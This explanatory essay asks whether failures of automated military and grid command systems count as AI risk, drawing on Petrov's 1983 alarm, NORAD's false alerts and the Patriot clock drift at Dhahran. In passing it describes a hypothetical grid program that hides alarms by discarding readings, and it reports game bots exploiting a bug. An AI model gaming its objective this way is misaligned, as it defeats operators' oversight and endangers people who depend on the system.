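# Whether failures of automated command and control systems count as AI risk

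## Automated command and control, and three senses of AI risk

A command and control system consists of the people, procedures and machines that gather information, decide what to do and pass orders to weapons or physical infrastructure. Examples include missile warning centres, air traffic control and the control rooms of power grids. Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s, and they have sometimes failed. The phrase "AI risk" is newer and has no settled meaning, so whether it covers these failures depends on how a writer defines it.

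Two false reports, more than forty years apart, show the difficulty. On 26 September 1983, the computers of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for early warning of missile attack, reported one incoming American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the reports false, and a later investigation attributed them to sunlight on high clouds.

The second dates from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that US forces planned to act on a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The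 Straits Times account relies on CNN's four anonymous sources and has no official confirmation.

Are both of these cases of AI risk, or only one, or neither?

### From sensing to action

A command and control system works in four stages: sensing, identification, decision and action. On a warship defending itself against aircraft and missiles, sensing starts with radar. Each sweep of the antenna picks up echoes, and a program called a tracker joins the echoes from successive sweeps into tracks, each with a position, course and speed. Identification means working out what a track represents, such as a friendly fighter, an airliner or an incoming missile. The crew and the ship's computers check the aircraft's height and speed, and whether it answers a coded radio challenge, keeps to a civil air route or is descending towards the ship. The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority,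 then has minutes or only seconds to decide whether to shoot. Action means launching a missile or firing a gun. Radar is then used to check the result, and the cycle begins again.

A power grid control room does much the same work, though it faces no enemy. Instruments at substations measure voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers, and send readings every few seconds. Because some readings arrive late and some are wrong, a program called a state estimator looks for the network condition that best fits all of them together, usually by minimizing the weighted sum of the squared differences between measured and calculated values. This is the identification step, and it also shows the operators whether losing one more line would overload the others. The operators then decide whether to raise the output of one power station, lower that of another or, as a last resort, cut off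 some customers. Signals to generators and breakers carry out the decision.

A machine can take over any of these steps, and in both examples machines have already taken over some of them. On a modern warship, computers join the radar echoes. Some ships carry air defence systems that, once the crew has switched them to an automatic mode, pick a target and fire without further approval, because a missile flying just above the waves leaves no time to discuss a response. On the grid, software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand level, and a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line in a fraction of a second. Systems differ mainly in which steps people still perform. Both of the false reports came from a machine's error at the identification step, and people still decided what to do about them.

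### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation is the use of a machine, built with any technique, to do a task that a person used to do. The relay and a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report are both examples.

Autonomy is harder to define, and even a single advisory body has changed its definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* paraphrases how the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, used the word in 2012: "the automation of a particular function within programmed limits". That makes autonomy little more than a synonym for automation. The board's 2016 study, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity with authority to act within specific boundaries. The board now considered a system whose rules allow no deviation to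 be automated, not autonomous.

The 2016 wording is the better one to keep because it separates two things that the earlier wording ran together. It defines autonomy as the latitude to choose among actions within bounds that someone has set. The relay has no autonomy in this sense. It acts without anyone's approval, faster than anyone could give it, but it has no choice of action, since a current above the threshold opens the breaker and a current below it does not.

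AI is a third concept, defined more by technique than by authority. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their capacity to adapt after deployment.

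The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to read them. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so on a warship the guidelines can help classify systems but impose no duties. A system must be able to infer to count as AI, so software that merely executes rules written entirely by people is outside the definition. The Commission also excludes basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple statistical prediction and aids to well-established methods of optimisation. It requires much less autonomy than the Defense Science Board does. A system has enough if it produces an output that no person has exactly specified, even if a person has to type in every input. A chatbot that names a ship's cargo therefore has some autonomy,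 even though it cannot order a boarding.

A tracker is a good test of where the line falls. The alpha-beta tracker, a simple textbook design, keeps an estimate of each aircraft's distance, $\hat{x}$, and of the rate at which that distance changes, $\hat{v}$. After a sweep of $T$ seconds it predicts the new distance as $\hat{x}+T\hat{v}$, takes the gap $r$ between the actual echo and the prediction, and corrects both estimates:

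$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}}=\hat{x}+T\hat{v}+\alpha r,\qquad \hat{v}_{\text{new}}=\hat{v}+\frac{\beta}{T}\,r$$

An aircraft 40,000 metres away and closing at 250 metres a second should be 39,000 metres away after a four-second sweep. Suppose the echo comes from 39,100 metres, so $r$ is 100. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the tracker estimates the distance as 39,050 metres and lowers the closing speed to 245 metres a second. An engineer chose both constants, and the program learned nothing from examples.

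The Commission does not mention trackers, so their classification has to be inferred, but this one seems to do only basic data processing. It follows fixed instructions, with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that software does only basic processing, and trackers of this kind have been used for decades. This counts against the possible objection that the tracker models the aircraft by assuming it flies straight at constant speed.

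An image classifier that tells tankers from warships in satellite photographs is an easier case. Its makers give it many correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its own labels match, without anyone writing down what a tanker looks like. The Commission gives image classifiers trained on labelled pictures as an example of an AI system, so this classifier counts as one.

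Some systems fall between the two. The Commission counts expert systems as AI. These programs apply the written-down knowledge of human specialists, as early tools for medical diagnosis did. A ship's computer that applied experienced officers' rules of thumb to label a track hostile might therefore count as AI, or it might be excluded as a set of human-written rules. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft version's examples for seeming to lack "an obvious underlying logic", and the same criticism applies to the final text on this point. The Commission calls the guidelines non-binding and warns against applying the definition mechanically.

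### Error, fault and failure

Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes the definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary of systems and software engineering, and notes that other standards use the terms differently. An error is either a human action that produces an incorrect result or an incorrect state of the system. A fault is the form an error takes in software, or a defect in hardware. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits.

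In the tracker example, a programmer assumes that the antenna always takes two seconds to complete a sweep, and writes $T=2$ into the code. The mistaken assumption is the error and the constant is the fault. The tracker works correctly for months because the crew runs the radar at two seconds per sweep. Then they switch to a four-second sweep to see farther. The tracker now treats four seconds of movement as two, and after several sweeps it displays an airliner closing at 250 metres a second as closing at 500, a speed more typical of a missile. This wrong reading is the failure, and it may occur years after the error.

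This vocabulary is harder to apply to trained models. When a classifier labels a tanker as a warship, all of its code may be what the programmers intended. The wrong label results from millions of learned numbers, and an investigator may be unable to identify any one of them as the defect. The wrong label may not even count as a failure if the specification allowed for one in a hundred.

A system can also cause harm without failing to meet its specification. Khlaaf objects to the habit, common among AI developers, of treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intend. In safety engineering, the question is whether the system harms its surroundings. In her example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake,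 accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car can meet the first requirement while breaking the second. The distinction between what the makers intended and what harm resulted also separates the competing uses of "AI risk".

### Narrow, middle and broad

Khlaaf assesses a risk by the probability and severity of a hazard, so a risk can exist even if nobody has died. Neither the Soviet alarm nor the ship report led to an attack or a boarding, so each should be judged by whether the harm it might have caused would have counted as AI harm.

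In the narrow sense, AI risk is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, which is usually called misalignment. Such risks were in the news when the ship report came out. The Straits Times mentions a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that the technology might escape human control, and a colleague who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

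Neither of the opening cases is AI risk in this sense. Oko's computers misread sunlight, and nothing in the usual accounts suggests an aim behind the misreading. The chatbot was an AI system, but CNN's sources describe a wrong identification and offer no evidence that it would have answered differently if a different answer had been needed to bring about a boarding. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) attributes the danger in the ship case to people making decisions with the help of AI, not to "superintelligent sovereign software".

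In the middle sense, AI risk is harm to which the use, misuse or malfunction of an AI component contributed, regardless of aims. An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its output comes from a trained model or another technique generally called AI. The ship report qualifies if CNN's sources are right. The Soviet alarm does not qualify if Oko's software ran on fixed rules, which seems likely for a system of its date. A reader who counts rule-based recognition as AI, as the Commission does for expert systems, could argue for including the alarm.

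It is unclear what "contributed" covers in this definition. Keating also discusses the American bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data in Maven, a targeting system he describes as AI command and control, but Maven's role in the strike is still in question. AI contributed if a component of Maven made a wrong inference from the old data. The case is much weaker if Maven only stored an outdated entry that a person then read, since any database could have done the same.

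In the broad sense, AI risk is harm from handing consequential decisions to any automated system, whatever technique it uses. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, come close to this sense. Their catalogue of AI failures includes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, and the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, in which trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent. They argue that such cases belong because people tend to stop calling a technique "AI" once it becomes commonplace, and because ordinary software can fail in ways that foreshadow the failures of AI. That argument depends on ordinary software being similar to AI, whereas the broad sense depends on decisions being handed to an automated system and would apply even if the similarity were slight.

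Some harms count as AI risk in the middle sense but not in the broad sense. For example, a forger who uses an image generator to fake a general's orders has misused an AI component but hasn't delegated any decision to it.

Whether the opening cases count as AI risk depends on what a "decision" is. No machine chose to retaliate in 1983 or to board a ship in 2026, so neither case counts if only the final order is a decision. But a finding that missiles are on their way, or that a cargo is nuclear, determines much of what happens next, and people who use "AI risk" in the broad sense generally mean to include such findings. On that reading, both cases count, and so would a false trip by an electromechanical relay with no software, if it cut power to a hospital.

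## How accident investigations classify causes

Whether a failure counts as AI risk in the narrow or middle sense depends on its cause. Most readers learn the cause from an investigator's report or from a database entry based on such reports. The person compiling the entry usually picks the cause from a fixed list. If the list has no category for a machine that pursued an aim its makers did not intend, the database will show no such cases, even if some occurred.

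### The lists in use

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, moderated an online digest of computer mishaps called the Risks Forum. In his index to the cases, *Illustrative Risks to the Public* (2015), he tags each one with letters. An *r* marks a problem with the requirements, *f* a flaw in the design or its implementation, *d* trouble during development, and *e* a botched upgrade or bad maintenance. An *h* marks accidental misuse, a capital *H* intentional misuse, and *i* confusion at the interface between people and machine. An *m* marks hardware malfunctions, including acts of God, and a capital *M* electronic interference. An *a* marks cases involving animals, such as a turtle that got tangled in a discarded beacon and set off a large Coast Guard search.

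Neumann's index can tag a case with several letters, each for a type of cause. In one case, a breakdown cut off air traffic communications around Los Angeles. Staff forgot a routine restart, a known software flaw took effect after 49.7 days of running, and the backup failed too. (A 32-bit millisecond counter runs out after $2^{32}$ milliseconds, or 49.7 days.) Neumann tags the case *h*, *f* and *m*, and doesn't say which was the real cause. The index has a chapter on robots and artificial intelligence, but that is a subject heading, like the ones for ships and elections, and no letter stands for a program with an aim of its own.

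The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2012 text defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Its open-ended list of causes includes human error, failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy action and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The phrase "intended or designed" also covers a system that does what its design prescribes but not what anyone intended.

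Lists of causes made specifically for AI are newer. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed a common record format for AI incidents in telecommunications, energy and similar networks. They compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found neither had a field for an incident's causes. Their format adds one with four options: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error (such as a missed alert), security vulnerability, and "human-related AI errors", which include design flaws and lapses of oversight.

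*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) also uses four headings to group the risks of software that would advise air and missile defence crews: operational failure, AI programming error, adversarial attack and human-machine interaction. One example is an attack on the learning process, in which an enemy repeatedly sends small swarms of harmless drones towards a ship until the ship's software learns to treat such swarms as no threat, and then sends a hostile one.

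| Kind of cause | Neumann | Directive 3000.09 (2012 text) | Agarwal and Nene | Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | Requirements, design flaws, development problems | Not named | Design flaws, under human error | Not named |
| Code and settings | Implementation flaws | Coding errors | Misconfiguration | AI programming error |
| Operators and interfaces | Accidental misuse, interface confusion | Human error, human-machine interaction | Oversight errors | Human-machine interaction |
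| Upkeep | Bad maintenance or upgrades | Not named | Missed maintenance alerts | Not named |
| Equipment and surroundings | Malfunction, interference, animals | Malfunctions, degraded communications | Not named | Operational failure |
| Hostile action | Intentional misuse | Cyber attack, jamming, decoys and others | Exploited weaknesses | Adversarial attack |
| Unforeseen situations | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
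| System pursuing an unintended aim | No | Not named, but the list is open | No | No |

Suppose engineers train a program to minimize a power grid's overload alarms, and it learns to do so by discarding the readings that trigger them. Neumann would probably tag the case *r*, for a bad requirement. Cruz and colleagues would presumably call it a programming error. Agarwal and Nene's incident type "AI mismanagement" covers faulty AI decisions, but they would still need to assign a cause, and the closest are misconfiguration and design flaws. Under the directive, the program has failed because it did not perform as intended, but an investigator would have to name the cause without help from the list. All of these entries would be accurate, since somebody did choose a poor measure of success, but they would not distinguish this case from a mistyped setting.

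Scott and Yampolskiy rejected an earlier ten-part version of Neumann's list because it covered hardware, which they thought increasingly irrelevant, and did not cover software well enough. They replaced it with several scales, including one for "agency" that runs from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious, but covers only human intention. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) later reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database for agency and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In two of these, they thought the AI itself could be considered the malicious agent. Computer-controlled players in a video game had exploited a bug to overpower human opponents, and Wikipedia bots had fought one another with competing edits. Williams and Yampolskiy attributed both cases to goals that put the software in conflict with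 others. The Wikipedia case probably did not involve an unintended aim, since the bots were carrying out their makers' conflicting wishes.

### Four theories of how accidents happen

An investigator's theory of accidents affects where they look for causes, even before a list limits which ones they can record. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, tests his own theory against the two that dominate the study of military accidents, normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Nancy Leveson of MIT offers safety engineers another theory.

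Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways its operators neither expect nor understand, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. In a complex system, small faults sooner or later combine in a way no one planned for. Tight coupling then spreads the trouble through the system before anyone has worked out what is happening. The remedies conflict, because tight coupling calls for central control to deal with mishaps that escalate quickly, while complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot who know the equipment. Perrow concluded that no organisation can fully do both, so a system with both properties will eventually have an accident.

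Ding illustrates the theory with a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system at the same time as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. By chance, the last block of genuine messages ended in 001 and the tape's first block began with 002. According to the theory, even software without bugs can contribute to an accident by making the whole system more complex and more tightly coupled.

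High reliability theory began with organisations that were hard to explain with Perrow's theory, including the US Navy's nuclear carrier and submarine communities, which run dangerous and complicated technology with excellent safety records. Researchers found that these organisations put safety first, built in redundancy, trained constantly and let experienced people near the work make decisions, even if that meant bypassing some procedures. A shared culture kept those decisions consistent, which allowed the organisations to avoid Perrow's dilemma. In Ding's reading of this theory, a software failure is a failure to train operators well enough to manage the software.

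Normal accident theory and high reliability theory conflict less than they seem to. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile them by considering how organisations change over time. A good organisation starts out with sound procedures, but its staff gradually drift away from them because short cuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. An emergency then forces everyone to work closely together again, and they no longer know how. High reliability theory fits the early years, and normal accident theory fits the emergency. Considering time also somewhat weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable", since an accident that would take two centuries to happen hardly matters in a system that is retired after thirty years.

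In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson explains accidents in terms of control instead of breakdown. She treats safety as something that a hierarchy of controllers must enforce. A controller may be a program, an operator, a commander or a procurement office. Each one acts on a model of what it controls and corrects that model from feedback. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits. The investigator therefore asks whether a controller failed to give a necessary command, gave a harmful one, gave one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped one too soon or too late. The investigator then asks why that decision seemed right to the controller at the time. Usually, the controller's model no longer matched reality.

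All of this can happen without any part breaking. Software does not wear out, and according to Leveson it mostly causes harm by carrying out requirements that overlooked some situation. Her older definitions, which Scott and Yampolskiy quote from a 1995 book, already distinguish failures from accidents. A failure occurs when a system or one of its parts does not do its expected job for a specified time under specified environmental conditions. An accident is an undesired and unplanned, but "not necessarily unexpected", event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Under these definitions, an accident can happen without a failure, as with Khlaaf's self-driving car.

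Ding thinks the two older theories start their analysis too late, after the military has put the system into service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and users try it out near the end. By then it is too late and too expensive to change much, so confusing displays remain when the system enters service. Designers never learn how crews will use the equipment, so hazards stay hidden, and even a hazard that testers find may remain because fixing it would mean starting again. A program can meet every technical requirement and still fail, in Ding's sense, because its developers did not build it around what users needed.

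Ding's evidence for his proposed mechanism is good, but his evidence for how widely it applies is weaker. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers use to illustrate the rival theories, including the Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which makes it harder to accuse him of picking easy cases. But all of his cases are American, and he compares the accidents with only one success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force relied on planning software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which built its tools in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the surge in flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding points out that this was a single mission, and that continuous updating may be the wrong approach for nuclear command and control.

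### The clock at Dhahran

In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the area did not fire at the missile. The US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, explained why in a February 1992 report.

After the Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next look and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If it finds nothing there, it drops the object as a false detection. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in whole tenths of a second and converted to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals:

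$$\tfrac{1}{10}=0.0001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers held 24 bits, which left 23 places after the point. The machine dropped the rest, so every tick lost

$$2^{-24}+2^{-25}+2^{-28}+2^{-29}+\cdots=\frac{0.1}{2^{20}}\approx 9.54\times10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}.$$

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or $100\times3600\times10=3{,}600{,}000$ ticks. The total loss was

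$$3{,}600{,}000\times 9.54\times10^{-8}\approx 0.34\ \text{seconds}.$$

A Scud travels close to 2,000 metres in a second, so a timing error of a third of a second matters. The General Accounting Office put the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 metres. The same calculation for 20 hours of running gives a shift of about 137 metres, which the office judged was already enough to put a Scud outside the gate.

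A clock that loses one part in a million does no harm if the program uses it consistently, because subtracting one time from another nearly cancels the loss. Over a second, the remaining error would misplace a Scud by about two millimetres. The program must therefore have compared a time that had drifted with one that had not drifted as far.

Engineers would call the shortened constant the fault and the missed Scud the failure. According to Ding, technical specialists knew about the fault and had already written a patch, but did not prioritize it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart. The General Accounting Office found that Israeli crews had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. Four days before the attack, the Army's Patriot office warned users that "very long" running times could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too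 long. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The system at Dhahran was tightly coupled, which is one mark of a normal accident, since a crew has very little time to deal with an incoming missile. Ding says the failure was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. But Williams and Yampolskiy describe a normal accident as one whose events and interactions the system's operators cannot comprehend, and nothing in the usual accounts suggests that the crew could see the clock drifting. The night probably looked uneventful to them. Followers of Perrow could fairly call the failure a normal accident, though it would be a weak example because people elsewhere had understood the interaction for two weeks.

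Ding also denies that a better culture or structure within the Army could have prevented the deaths. I think he is wrong, because a restart set the count back to zero. After eight hours the gate was off by only about 55 metres, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the Scud in view without new software. The Israeli crews noticed an oddity and reported it, much as high reliability theory recommends, but nobody on the American side turned "very long" into a number of hours. On this reading, the software failure was that nobody had told the crew how to manage the program.

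For Leveson, the dangerous step was the battery's failure to issue a launch command. Its computer withheld the command because its model of the incoming missile's position was wrong by several hundred metres. The Patriot office also had a faulty model, since it believed that crews restarted their machines often. Feedback from Israel had begun to correct that belief, but too slowly. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, the software may not have failed at all, although the event was an accident whichever definition is used. The Army had planned for batteries that moved often to avoid attack and ran for only a few hours in one place, so running for 100 hours fell outside the specified conditions.

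Ding traces the deaths to the distance between the Army's users and Raytheon, the contractor that wrote the software. Designers who had watched crews at work would have known that a battery guarding a fixed base runs around the clock. This argument is partly persuasive, but the Army changed how it used the Patriot years after the original design, and Raytheon could not have foreseen a war in Saudi Arabia by consulting users early on. His case is stronger on the slow repair, which took longer than Kessel Run's 12 hours, although flight-scheduling software is much easier to patch quickly than a weapon.

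Under none of the four readings does the battery have an aim of its own. It followed its instructions about where to search, and would have kept doing so whatever the consequences. As far as anyone has reported, its tracker did not use a trained model either. The Dhahran failure can count as AI risk only in the broad sense, which covers it because people had left a machine to decide whether there was a missile in the sky.

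### Where an inquiry stops

Each of these explanations identifies a cause at a different point in the same sequence. The battery missed the Scud because it searched in the wrong place. It searched there because its clock had drifted, and the drift had grown large because the crew had not restarted the computer. They had not restarted it because the warning gave no figure, which was because the Patriot office assumed short running times, an assumption that went back to the original requirements. An inquiry could correctly report a software fault if it stopped at the clock, human error if it stopped at the crew, or a procurement failure if it continued to the requirements.

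Investigators tend to stop tracing causes when they reach one that they know how to recognise and their appointing body can act on, or when time or money runs out. The events themselves don't determine where to stop, so a finding of "human error" or "software fault" reflects the inquiry as well as the accident.

The crash of Northwest Airlines flight 255 killed 156 people. The crew had not set the flaps for take-off, and the computer that should have warned them did not, because a circuit breaker had cut off the warning system. Neumann's index lists five causes for the crash: accidental misuse, interface confusion, a design flaw, a hardware malfunction and a requirements problem. The official report blamed pilot error and a power loss that investigators could not attribute to anyone. A federal jury later blamed the crew.

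An inquiry's findings can change when it looks further back. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army Research Laboratory set up the Patriot Vigilance Project, which began by asking whether operators had been alert enough. Ding reports that the project later widened its scope to 20 years of the system's development and concluded by warning against blaming the operators too much. It pointed to faulty initial concepts that were hard and expensive to correct later.

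The cause assigned to an accident can also depend on who investigates it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, concluded that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering and thrust controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Both institutions considered human and design factors, however. The board also found that the watchstanders were acutely fatigued, and a Navy review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators.

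Ding makes a stronger claim about the military's own boards of inquiry, that they tend to avoid the design process because the serving officers who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. He cites a single interview for this, with C. W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents. He also notes that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. That count doesn't establish why the board left RCA out.

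One defense of the boards is that they answer the question in their orders. If a board's orders are to establish what happened on one ship on one morning, and whether anyone deserves punishment, then ten-year-old contracts are outside its mandate, and its members may know nothing about software procurement. Other bodies examine those matters. The General Accounting Office published its criticism of the testing of the Vincennes's combat system three weeks after the shootdown, based on interviews it had finished months earlier. Military inquiries also sometimes look beyond the operator, as at Dhahran, where the Army's own investigators identified the software error.

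I think the reply defends the officers convincingly, but the arrangement much less so. The report comes out the same whether the officers had narrow orders or were reluctant to look further. Identifying a bug in the Patriot's clock also doesn't explain why the Army and its contractor expected the clock to run for only a few hours. Later compilers have to work from these reports, and Agarwal and Nene's format has a field for the cause of an incident but none for who determined the cause or how far back they looked.

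## Hardware and software faults

Investigators who examine only the machine tend to call any failure a bug or a glitch. People use "bug" for mistyped lines of code, which seem like poor candidates for AI risk, but also for some very different failures.

### What counts as a bug

In the strict sense, a bug is a fault that makes a program depart from its specification, the written account of what it should do. The radar tracker that mistook four seconds of movement for two could have failed because of a bug or for other reasons. It had a bug if the specification called for the antenna's current sweep time and the programmer wrote the constant 2 instead. If the specification itself gave two seconds for every sweep, the programmer followed it correctly and the specification was wrong. If the program stored the correct value, 4, and a failing memory chip returned 2, the fault was in the hardware.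 A tracker with no defect can also go wrong on an input that nobody foresaw, such as two aircraft crossing so closely that it attaches each one's echoes to the other's track.

The answer depends on which document counts as the specification. Every false alarm is a bug if the specification is just "warn of attacks and of nothing else", while no program has bugs if the code is its own specification. A sensible middle choice is the requirements the programmers worked from. By that test, the clock drift at Dhahran was at least partly a specification error, because the Army had planned for Patriot batteries to run for hours, not days.

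### False attacks on American screens, 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected satellite and radar data and sent warnings to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memorandum to President Carter that a test attack scenario had entered the live display (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The screens showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, while the radars that should have been tracking them showed none. Officers noticed such contradictions within about a minute, but ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, although he was not aboard.

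According to Brown, a conference of senior officers dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. That account may be too simple, because a later posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

How the scenario reached the live display is also unclear. The familiar explanation is the training tape in Ding's account, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects the story that a tape was loaded by mistake. In its account, NORAD's computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack when the simulation "inexplicably" passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly. The General Accounting Office, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981),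 blamed NORAD's practice of testing software on the same computers it used for missile warning. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million.

If this finding is correct, the warning program had no bug. It received data describing an attack and displayed an attack, as its designers intended. If another program was supposed to keep test data out and let it through, that program had a bug, but no investigator has identified one.

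*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how a failed chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a chip failed in the device that assembled these messages, 2s randomly replaced some of the zeros. In the standard computer codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one unreliable bit would be enough to cause this error.

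At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. When the Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, NORAD had no sign of an attack. Brown told Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. Engineers made an emergency change to the program to catch a repeat, and this change may have contained the only real software bug in the incident. When the error came back on 6 June, the changed program did not catch it at once, and the crews started their engines again.

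The 1980 alarms, which sent crews running to their bombers, combined a broken chip with a wrong message specification. A test message in a different format could not have announced an attack, whatever digits the chip put in it. A simple parity check would probably have helped too. The sender counts the ones in a message and adds a bit that makes the total even. If a fault then changes one bit, the total is odd, and the receiver rejects the message. The sender has to add the bit before the message reaches the faulty part, or the bit will match the wrong digits. NORAD later added checks of this general kind, changed the format and installed a display of its outgoing messages. GAO attributed the failures of 1979 and 1980 to "operational procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages".

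Accounts disagree about which of these alarms led to a famous telephone call, in which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive put it in November 1979 and Kimball (2019) on 3 June 1980. The details favour Kimball. The call came at three in the morning, about half an hour after the June alarm began, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a chip produces when it turns zeros into 2s. (An earlier figure in the same story, 250, does not fit.)

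Hart and Goldwater denied that the alarms of June 1980 had brought the United States close to nuclear war, saying that people had evaluated the data at every step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true if a premature reaction includes starting a bomber's engines.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Warning systems also raise alarms when every part works. American satellites scanned for the heat of a missile's motor and compared what they detected with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar, and a detector strict enough to ignore them all might miss a launch. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980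 preventable, but thought that false launch reports from radar could recur, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was one of the exceptions. The Oko satellites monitored American missile fields from elongated orbits. That night the sun, a satellite and high clouds over North Dakota lined up in a rare way, and the reflected light looked like a missile launch. Engineers responded by comparing the reports with those of a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and views the same clouds from another angle.

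Nothing in the usual accounts suggests that the program departed from its requirements, so it was probably correct but met an input its designers hadn't foreseen. The specification was arguably wrong, though, because sunlight on clouds is common and the designers should have foreseen it. The fix is consistent with this, since it changed what the system compared. Some doubt remains about the code, because Petrov later said that investigators had found other bugs in the system.

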